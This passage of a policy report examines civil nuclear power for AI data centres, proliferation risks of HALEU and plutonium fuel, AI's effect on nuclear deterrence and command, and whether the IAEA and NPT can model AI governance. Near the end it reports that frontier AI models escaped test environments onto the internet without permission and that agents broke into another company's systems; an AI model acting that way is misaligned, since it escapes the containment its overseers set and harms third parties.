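| High-assay low-enriched uranium (5 to 20 per cent) | Google with Kairos, Amazon with X-energy, Meta with TerraPower | Much closer to weapons grade | Some forms are hard to reprocess |
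| Recycled fuel, including plutonium | Meta with Oklo | Reprocessing can separate bomb material | Close monitoring, and reactors that consume plutonium |

High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, lets a reactor be smaller and run longer before refuelling. *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?* (Prasad, 2024) lists TerraPower, X-energy, Kairos and Oklo among the companies pursuing it. Their deals with Google, Amazon and Meta come to about 4.8 gigawatts, more than a third of the March total.

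HALEU worries analysts because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early, so a country that holds the fuel has much less left to do. HALEU is still officially low-enriched uranium, so the IAEA applies the same significant quantity and conversion time (three to twelve months) to it as to ordinary reactor fuel.

In 2024 five specialists argued in the journal Science that this is too relaxed. They included Scott Kemp, whose study of Pakistan's centrifuges Montgomery cites, and Richard Garwin, who helped design the first American hydrogen bomb. They argued that some HALEU may be usable in a weapon without further enrichment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the five concluded that countries able to obtain and process it "would be only days away from a bomb", and called for a new official review.

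The NNSA replied in January 2025 that it had regularly evaluated the risks, though its reports were largely classified, and that it was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the danger depended on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). IPFM is an international panel on fissile materials that one of the five specialists co-founded. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because the government keeps most of its evidence secret, but Hruby's point about form is fair. X-energy and Kairos plan to use TRISO fuel, in which tough coatings surround tiny grains of uranium. VCDNP's *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications* (2024) explains that there is no practical technology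 for reprocessing this fuel, so specialists consider it a low risk for now.

HALEU also has a good reputation among people who work to remove bomb material from research reactors, where it replaces highly enriched uranium. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) credits it with reducing the world's dependence on weapons-grade material, and reports that 1.7 tonnes of it arrived from Japan in March 2026, the agency's largest international shipment of uranium. Both reputations are deserved, because HALEU takes a country further from a bomb when it replaces weapons-grade fuel in a research reactor, but closer to one when it replaces ordinary fuel in power stations.

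Uncertain fuel supply adds to the problem. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) finds that estimates of demand for HALEU vary and that supply may not meet near-term needs. A country that had bought a reactor but couldn't rely on anyone to supply its fuel would have a defensible reason to build an enrichment plant.

### Plutonium for sale

The Trump administration is also offering reactor companies about 20 tons of weapons-grade plutonium from dismantled warheads, well over 2,000 significant quantities. The Energy Department had been diluting and disposing of some of its surplus plutonium until an executive order in May 2025 required it to stop and look for alternatives. *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the department chose five companies for advanced negotiations in June 2026. One is Oklo, which plans a 1.2-gigawatt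 site in Ohio for Meta and intends to run its reactors on reprocessed fuel. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board before joining the government and sold his shares.

Three Democratic members of Congress objected that the United States, which has discouraged reprocessing in other countries since the 1970s, would now be doing it at home. Ernest Moniz, the former energy secretary who co-chaired the Belfer Center task force, warned in 2025 that plutonium fuel could encourage states without nuclear weapons to develop technologies usable in weapons programmes.

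The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which favours recycling used fuel, replies that American restraint has not stopped geopolitical rivals from reprocessing, and that countries that built the bomb overwhelmingly got their material by other means. It adds that new methods can keep plutonium mixed with other materials and track it almost in real time. The historical claim holds for commercial recycling, partly because few countries ever had it, but North Korea got the plutonium for its first test by reprocessing reactor fuel. The argument about rivals is better but doesn't settle much, because China and Russia already have nuclear weapons. The countries that American restraint might influence are friendly ones such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

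### Does faster licensing weaken standards?

The American government wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and to have ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. In May 2025 President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to decide on new applications within eighteen months. The commission completed more than 700 licensing actions that year, 90 per cent of them ahead of schedule, while losing many of its staff. It finished new rules for advanced reactor designs in March 2026. The energy and defence departments can now approve some pilot reactors themselves.

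Critics cited by Pendleton and Schuessler think cutting staff at an agency already struggling to replace an ageing workforce could endanger the public. Moniz warned that a less independent regulator could allow rushed reactors "with safety and security flaws", and that a serious accident would set the industry back for a long time. Finishing early shows that the commission has become faster, but not whether its staff still find as many faults.

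Most of this criticism concerns accidents. Hurried design also matters for weapons, because a plant sold abroad lacks whatever its designer left out, including places for inspectors' equipment. The NNSA estimates that drilling one hole in a finished plant for an IAEA camera could cost more than $100,000. It has helped ten American companies plan for safeguards and security, and is starting to help them produce less weapons-usable material. But companies have to ask for this help, and one hurrying to get a licence has less time to do so.

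Slow reactor construction by American companies also hurts nonproliferation. The last large American reactor project, in Georgia, finished seven years late. A country that wants electricity soon can buy a reactor from Russia instead, which leaves the United States without a contract in which to set nonproliferation conditions.

### Selling reactors with conditions

The Belfer Center task force wants the United States to regain its place as a nuclear exporter. It calculates that China and Russia led about 84 per cent of new reactor projects worldwide in early 2025. Russia lends the money, builds the plant, supplies the fuel and takes back the used fuel. It requires no nonproliferation commitments beyond the standard international safeguards and supplier rules.

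The task force would use reactor sales to discourage enrichment and reprocessing, which the NPT permits under inspection. Most countries have concluded that either is too expensive on a commercial scale, but they don't want to give up the right. The task force therefore proposes ways to make national plants unnecessary. Neighbouring countries could share the stages of fuel production or own a plant jointly, as Britain, the Netherlands and two German utilities own Urenco. The IAEA already keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. American allies could also form a consortium that delivers fresh fuel and takes back used fuel, as Russia does. If a country insisted on its own plant, suppliers would press it to accept more monitoring than the Additional Protocol requires, perhaps around the clock.

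These ideas are sensible but have known weaknesses. A. Q. Khan stole his centrifuge plans from Urenco, so a shared plant needs to protect its designs strictly, as the task force acknowledges. Taking back used fuel requires somewhere to put it, and the United States has no permanent store even for its own, which sits at 79 sites in 39 states. The group's precedent for conditions is the pressure that ended weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. But in those cases Washington threatened to withdraw arms sales and military protection as well as nuclear help, and a reactor contract alone would have given it much less influence.

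The task force also wants the government to consider proliferation when it decides which designs to fund, and to treat designs that need separated plutonium as riskier. Nine months after the task force's report, the Energy Department picked companies to receive plutonium.

Saudi Arabia is the current test of conditional exports, although the debate about it has had little to do with data centres. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 22 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, American politicians had debated for years whether to insist on the "gold standard", a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates made that promise in 2009. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* reports that the Saudi agreement contains no such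 promise and opens a possible route to enrichment in the kingdom, at first below 5 per cent and later perhaps up to 20 per cent.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes the US-Saudi nuclear deal. Others want to keep the deal and reduce its risks, as the title of Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) suggests. Outsiders had trouble checking the terms because the administration sent Congress a wholly classified text, which AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) calls unusual. The agreement takes effect unless Congress votes to stop it, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expects it to take effect later that month.

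If Cato has the terms right, the deal shows the limits of the task force's plan, because a supplier that badly wants a sale gives up the conditions the sale was meant to secure. Rising demand from data centres could make this worse by giving more countries a good reason to buy reactors, which would leave sellers with more sales to lose if they insist on strict conditions.

### From exposed submarines to a new bomb

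Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving an attack, so that the victim can strike back. Governments hide them in submarines or move them around on lorries and trains. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes how advanced AI might combine faint signals, such as slight changes in water temperature or the traces of a submarine's wake, to find what has been hidden. To turn that into a new nuclear state, five things would have to happen:

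1. AI makes submarines and mobile missiles much easier to find.
2. Methods of finding them improve faster than methods of hiding them.
3. Leaders come to believe this.
4. An ally of a nuclear power concludes that its protector's promise is worth less.
5. The ally decides that its own bomb is the best remedy.

If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have a 1 in 32 chance. That number only illustrates how quickly such arguments weaken as they get longer. Some of the steps are much better supported than others.

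AI will plausibly help find weapons, since the work is largely finding patterns in huge volumes of sensor data. But software can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded, and a quiet submarine in a large ocean may leave very little to record.

However, the essay predicts that AI will help whoever is hiding as much as whoever is searching, so any lead may be brief. Both sides in the Ukraine war already use decoys that imitate the look, heat and radar reflection of real equipment. Underwater drones could imitate submarines, and AI could insert false images into a satellite feed.

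It may also be hard to measure, which makes the third step more likely than the first two. A leader who can't tell whether the other side has found the submarines may assume the worst, and that belief could cause the damage even if the technology never works. The Modern War Institute essay notes that the uncertainty could also make everyone more cautious, because a country thinking of striking first couldn't be sure of finding every weapon.

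The same technology could push American allies towards a bomb or away from one, depending on whether the United States or China was ahead. If China could find American submarines, Japan and South Korea would have reason to worry. If the United States could find Chinese missiles, its promise to defend those allies would become more believable, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. The doubts that the Belfer Center task force describes in Warsaw, Berlin and Seoul are about American politics, so even a perfectly hidden submarine fleet would not remove them.

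If an ally fears that AI could find its protector's hundreds of nuclear weapons, it has a good argument against building a handful of its own. To justify building them, it would have to believe that they would be safer than its protector's. But a new arsenal would be small and probably based on land, its owner would have little practice at hiding it, and it would be a target until it was ready.

AI seems more likely to hurt nonproliferation by a slower route. Nuclear powers that fear their weapons could be destroyed can build more of them, spread them out or prepare to launch them sooner. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a magazine editorial (Kimball, 2026), describes the United States, China and Russia as seeking larger or more varied arsenals to close gaps they see in their deterrents. AI could give them another reason to do so. This would hurt nonproliferation even if no country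 lost faith in its protector, because larger arsenals further weaken the disarmament half of the NPT's bargain.

### Could better conventional weapons replace a bomb?

AI might also reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. The task force suggests that long-range drones, hypersonic missiles and regional missile defences could appeal to some states as ways to threaten a stronger enemy without some of the drawbacks of a bomb. For example, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to attack Russian bombers in 2025. South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against North Korea's arsenal, and better tracking would make that plan more convincing.

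AI-enabled conventional weapons work best as an alternative to nuclear weapons for rich countries with strong industries and allies, which could also build a bomb most easily. Unlike a secret nuclear program, buying missiles doesn't break a treaty, bring sanctions, or leave a country vulnerable for years before the weapons are ready. So for a government like South Korea's, AI-enabled conventional weapons may well do more to discourage building a bomb than the fear that submarines could be detected does to encourage it.

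The effect on their opponents is the opposite. A country that can't match its enemy's sensors and precise missiles may see a nuclear weapon as the only way to make the enemy stop. Iran had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026, and the task force thinks the first round of strikes probably strengthened Iranians who argue that only a bomb would protect the regime. North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons, might build more if it feared South Korea could find its launchers.

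Conventional weapons also can't do everything nuclear weapons can. Ukraine's drones have damaged Russia's bombers, but Russia's nuclear threats still make other governments cautious about how much they help Ukraine. The task force thinks the war may have increased the perceived value of nuclear weapons, especially if Russia appears to win. A government choosing between drones and nuclear weapons could find evidence for either in that war.

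### What governments have agreed

Diplomats have concentrated on a narrower subject, the use of AI in the systems that warn of an attack and carry a leader's orders to nuclear forces. The 2026 NPT Review Conference produced no agreement on this subject and dropped even a draft reference to human control. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

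The UN General Assembly had gone further in late 2025, when it adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. About 115 states voted for the resolution, fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained. The resolution isn't binding, so the vote mainly shows where governments stand.

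Several nuclear-armed states accept much of the principle in their own words.

| State | Public position on human control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
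| Russia | Ambiguous; reportedly keeps a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliation and is developing an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle |
| North Korea | Stated in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system |

The 2022 wording is broader than the American and Chinese statement because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision itself. The difference matters because many governments want software to sort warnings, though few are likely to let it launch a missile. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, points out that it is often unclear whether phrases such as "human in the loop" cover the assessment of early warnings or the choice of targets. Kimball adds that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment.

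North Korea's statement doesn't mention AI, and "automatic" may describe standing orders to officers. Russia's Perimeter system predates modern AI. Some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled version, arguing that an enemy would be less tempted to strike first if retaliation were certain. Countries build these systems because they fear losing their leaders or weapons in a first strike, so if AI increases that fear, they will also be more tempted to automate retaliation.

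### Why states without the bomb bring up disarmament

Many countries without nuclear weapons connect human control of those weapons to the disarmament promise in the NPT, rather than treating it as a purely technical safeguard. In their view, the treaty gave five countries a temporary right to keep their weapons while they negotiated disarmament, so new AI systems for nuclear forces look to them like preparation to keep those weapons for decades.

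A rule that a human must decide on nuclear use also implies that a human may do so. Ninety-eight members of the NPT have signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, and they can hardly endorse a better procedure for using them. The UN resolution's phrase about eliminating nuclear weapons avoids this problem by making human control a temporary measure. The phrase probably also makes the text harder for nuclear-armed states to accept, because several of them already accept human control but don't want a UN vote to tie it to a disarmament promise they aren't keeping.

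States without nuclear weapons may delay a modest agreement that would make an accidental war less likely if they insist on linking the two subjects, and such a war would kill people in their countries too. But dropping the link would mean giving up a rare occasion when the nuclear powers want something from them. Their strongest complaint may be that nobody reports back to them. Kimball notes that there are no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account, and that the nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice.

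Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes that the main nuclear powers formally commit to human control, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. Their engineers could also discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop software from escalating a conflict. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on this at their September 2026 summit. Regular reports look the most achievable, since each government could decide how much to reveal. Other NPT members could also question the reports at the treaty's next review, and the nuclear powers would not have to concede anything on disarmament first.

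## Is the nonproliferation system a good model for governing AI?

People who want international rules for AI in general, not only for its use in nuclear forces, often look to the same treaty and inspectors as a model. The nuclear system is the best-known case of rival governments agreeing to limit a dangerous technology. But governments built it in pieces over several decades, and some pieces have worked much better than others. A call to copy it can therefore mean very different things.

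### What people want to copy

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a proposal for governing AI on 22 May 2023, according to Quartz. It concerned "superintelligence", meaning AI more intelligent than people. An international authority similar to the IAEA would have the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

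Altman was still asking for "something like an IAEA" at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. By July he was proposing something closer to a club. In the Financial Times, he called for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He cited the IAEA, aviation safety, and financial standards as models.

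The same month, Demis Hassabis, who has since stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan that borrows even less from nuclear policy. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, independent experts would run it, and it would review new models for up to 30 days before release. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). In private talks, Hassabis compared the body's eventual international role with the IAEA's, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026).

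Some governments want to go straight to an international institution. In September 2026 Norway and Finland proposed one that would set standards, help with verification, and bring countries together when AI reaches certain capability levels. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal had 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign, and the signatories reject a slowdown in research, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026).

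Others, such as Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, start from the NPT. Belfield has proposed a treaty under which only countries with good enough regulation at home could own powerful chips. The American magazine Foreign Affairs described his proposal in a critical article in September 2026, which Minval Politika published in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem with the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI").

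### Forty-three attempts to learn from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web, and kept only works that engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. The review sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival countries, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

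Work on the early years deals largely with secrecy. Before any bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers can't rely on a secret lead, so they shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems.

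Writers on AI strategy borrow ideas from nuclear deterrence and export controls. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from racing to superintelligence because its rival could attack its AI infrastructure. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" combines rewards like the NPT's with export controls like those of the nuclear suppliers. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and deny nonmembers essential inputs such as chips.

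Writers on institutions often discuss the IAEA as a model, but most stress its limits. Those who write about domestic safety are more optimistic. Nuclear rules require an operator to show that its plant keeps certain risks below a set level, and several writers want AI developers to do the same. Others look at nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps its liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

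Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison is useful even though AI and nuclear technology are very different. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is true, but it doesn't answer the usual criticism. A prime minister who calls for an IAEA for AI is asking for an institution, and the differences between the two technologies affect whether that institution would work. Hatz's selection of papers also leans toward finding the comparison useful, because someone who found nothing useful in nuclear history would be unlikely to write a paper that fits the criteria.

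### The plan that failed in 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear technology was also the most ambitious. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries only the harmless activities. The committee thought that inspectors alone would fail, because they would have to judge what each government intended to do with its plants. If only the authority could own dangerous plants, any such plant owned by a country would be proof of cheating.

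Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed the plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

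Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose 2021 study of the plan Hatz summarises, blame the plan's failure on the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, domestic politics and too much secrecy. They think secrecy can harm AI policy too, because it worsens discussion inside governments and weakens the trust that cooperation needs. They also find it somewhat encouraging that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, so the shock of a new technology can briefly make more politically possible. They caution that they are reasoning from a single case.

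Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and they conclude that rivals will object to any AI plan that locks in one country's lead. Altman's forum and Hassabis's standards body are both open to this objection. In May 2026 an OpenAI executive said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China has asked for an organisation open to all countries and not led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

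The dispute over who should move first would also recur. American companies wouldn't want to pause until Chinese companies accepted inspectors, and China would have little reason to admit inspectors while the American companies were ahead.

### An inspectorate that leaves out the leaders

President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in 1953 was much more modest. Countries could have nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The IAEA opened four years later to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody misused it. At first its inspectors covered only the particular plants and material that governments had placed under safeguards. The NPT extended inspection to a country's whole civilian programme in the 1970s, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997, after Iraq had shown how much inspectors could miss.

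This can encourage supporters of an AI agency, since it shows that an agency can start with few powers and acquire more. But the IAEA took forty years to do so, and its largest gain in powers followed a failure that came to light only because Iraq had lost a war. AI companies release new models every few months. Hausenloy and Dennis, whose study of possible AI institutions is also in Hatz's review, warn that AI may develop faster than international bodies can respond.

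Governments can sometimes move quickly after an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a convention obliging them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something similar for AI. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A register is one of the easier things to copy from the nuclear system, since a country can report an accident without letting anyone into its laboratories.

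Inspection is harder to copy. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the United Nations should work inside AI laboratories as the IAEA works inside nuclear plants. American and British government institutes already test frontier models, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without that assurance. The question is fair, but the IAEA is a poor precedent because its main task is to check that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them. It has no right to inspect the laboratories where the United States, Russia or China design theirs.

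The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. An AI agency with the IAEA's actual powers would inspect nearly every country except those two. An agency able to inspect them would be more like the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, which the leading powers of 1946 could not agree to create. Most of the proposals cite the IAEA but would require powers it has never had.

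### What would the bargain be?

In an essay for a Federation of American Scientists roundtable held in February 2026, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, credits much of the NPT's success to its central bargain. Panda says AI would need a similar balance between countries that have the technology, countries that nearly have it and countries that don't, but thinks finding one "will remain a tall task".

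Countries without advanced AI would have to give something up, but it isn't obvious what. Most of them couldn't afford to train a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to, and other countries would gain little from the promise. Countries that nearly have the technology would give up far more and would probably be the hardest to persuade, much as India was with the NPT.

The reward would be access to the best models, as it would be in Altman's forum. According to Accascina, the American government recently used an export-control order to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later let about a hundred American institutions use it. European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington. This suggests that access is already valuable enough to bargain with, but also that other governments would want a firm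 guarantee of supply, which no American administration has offered.

Access to restricted models loses its value as a reward if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that governments will have far less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open models are good enough for most business uses, illicit activities and core military tasks. By the same reasoning, governments would have less reason to accept conditions in return for restricted models.

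Nobody has proposed a convincing AI counterpart to the NPT's disarmament promise. That promise made the inequality between members look temporary, and the nuclear powers' failure to keep it is now the main grievance about the treaty. An AI treaty could promise a share of the economic benefits instead, as in "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use. Governments can at least measure a share of the profits and hand it over every year.

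The NPT recognizes only countries that tested a bomb before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no other country can qualify. An AI agreement could easily avoid such a fixed cutoff. Belfield's condition is the quality of a country's regulation, which any government can improve. But someone would still have to judge which countries passed, and that would probably be the countries that make the chips.

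Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from acquiring that power. They see no comparable understanding about AI yet. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race") (Trager, 2026), a Greek translation of another Foreign Affairs article, describes Washington and Beijing as each convinced it must outrun the other. Their shared interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists may be a better place to start, because it resembles the interest that produced the NPT.

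### Private companies and copied software

Governments have controlled all nuclear weapons since they built the first ones, whereas private companies lead AI development. The Federation of American Scientists' report on its roundtable compares the Manhattan Project, which cost under $50 billion, with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres, most of it private. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts the American military's rules for nuclear weapons, which aim to keep them safe, secure and under positive control, with the business of AI, which depends on distributing models as widely as possible. The same essay notes that the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, is elected, while the executives who decide to release AI models are not.

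In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder uses this difference to argue for control. Governments don't let companies own nuclear weapons, and they closely regulate companies that use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, so Daalder sees no reason to exempt AI, which its own makers call comparably dangerous. Private ownership doesn't prevent inspection. American utilities run reactors under federal licences, and IAEA inspectors visit privately owned plants in other countries because the governments there have agreed to it. A more serious problem is that officials know less about AI than the companies do, whereas the government employed most of the experts when American officials set up nuclear regulation.

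A stronger objection is that AI models are easy to copy. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description, but a trained model is software, and its owner can copy it endlessly. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, because a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate their production. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this will last. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own.

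Nuclear knowledge spread too, but controls on material still slowed the countries that had it. Nuclear export controls also leaked, as the Khan network showed, and their main benefit was time. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls could gain time in the same way, and say the real question is how to use it. But this argument applies only before a company releases a model. The nuclear system has no equivalent of a finished weapon that anyone can download.

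### No natural line between safe and dangerous

The IAEA can say roughly how much plutonium is cause for concern, because physics largely determines how much a bomb needs. Panda doubts that anyone could set a similar threshold for AI. Compute matters, but so do data, training methods and system design, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips.

The IAEA's limit for plutonium partly reflects what its members will pay for, so a limit can be rough and still be useful. But the agency has been able to keep its limits for decades, whereas a limit on compute would need constant revision. Hassabis would instead define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, which their managers could update. However, a developer can't run the tests until it has built the model.

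Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no clear threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance, like that of aircraft or electricity. They concede that superintelligence could create a threshold by giving its inventor a lasting lead, but they call the idea unproven.

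Panda points out that outsiders might not notice an AI breakthrough. It would leave no radioactive fallout to detect, and even fallout can be hard to interpret. The world had known about the atomic bomb since Hiroshima, but when American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts argued over whether they came from a test or an accident, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviets had the bomb.

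AI has far more harmless uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while businesses in nearly every field can use AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need scarce inputs, but find no line between civilian and military AI. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring its enrichment, but the same language model can help one person debug a website and another attack it.

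Supporters of control reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models. Hassabis's plan exempts startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. The rules would place few burdens on most users, since they would limit developers. The rules wouldn't separate good uses of a frontier model from bad ones, so companies would still need their own filters and account checks.

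### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

The Foreign Affairs article in Minval Politika argues that AI has not yet had an event that turns fear into political action. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their models had left test environments and got onto the internet without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incidents alarmed Washington but were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage, so the article argues that they probably cannot sustain support for long-term oversight.

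Yet Hiroshima did not lead to control of the bomb. The Baruch Plan failed the following year, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the NPT took effect 25 years after the attack. By then China had the bomb too, and the two superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting it. Many people's horror at the bomb probably helped the treaty by making it easier for governments to give up the option of building one. But an AI disaster alone would not give the United States and China a reason to accept limits on themselves. Smaller incidents have already prompted proposals, including the Nordic one, and the lack of agreement between the leading powers looks like the larger obstacle.

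### How well did nuclear control work?

The Foreign Affairs article also questions the success of the system people want to copy, arguing that in many cases international institutions did less to hold back nuclear ambitions than pressure from the superpowers or the cost of the programmes.

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up under American pressure, which included rewards such as access to markets as well as threats.
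- Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation.
- Libya yielded to long British and American pressure.
- India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to resist pressure, and they built it.

Even two of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, France and China, stayed out until 1992.

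The article adds that the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. These events mostly concern the use of nuclear weapons rather than their spread, but people often cite the avoidance of nuclear war, along with the limited spread of the weapons, as proof that the system works.

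This criticism is largely right, though a partial success can still be worth having. It was never realistic to expect no new nuclear states, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 Kennedy feared. Asterisk points out that virtually every other invention of the period spread throughout the world. Nuclear weapons are therefore an unusual case, and one shouldn't expect a new technology to be contained as well.

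The criticism weakens the analogy mainly by showing that the United States could press South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs because it protected them. It has similar influence over some allies with AI ambitions. But it does not protect China, and no country protects the United States, so this kind of pressure would not work on either.

### The roundtable's case for small steps

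The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, brought more than 60 people together in Washington on 10 February 2026 to discuss these comparisons. They came from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, paid for the event and helped run it.

The participants found the comparison informative but incomplete. They thought international work on AI was necessary, but doubted that an IAEA-style body would suit AI or that anyone could recreate the whole nonproliferation regime for it. They suggested starting with voluntary commitments, small areas of agreement, exchanges between allies, and regular meetings of experts. Several thought calling AI a new Manhattan Project misleads Washington, because the government isn't the main developer of AI and can't rely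 on central secrecy.

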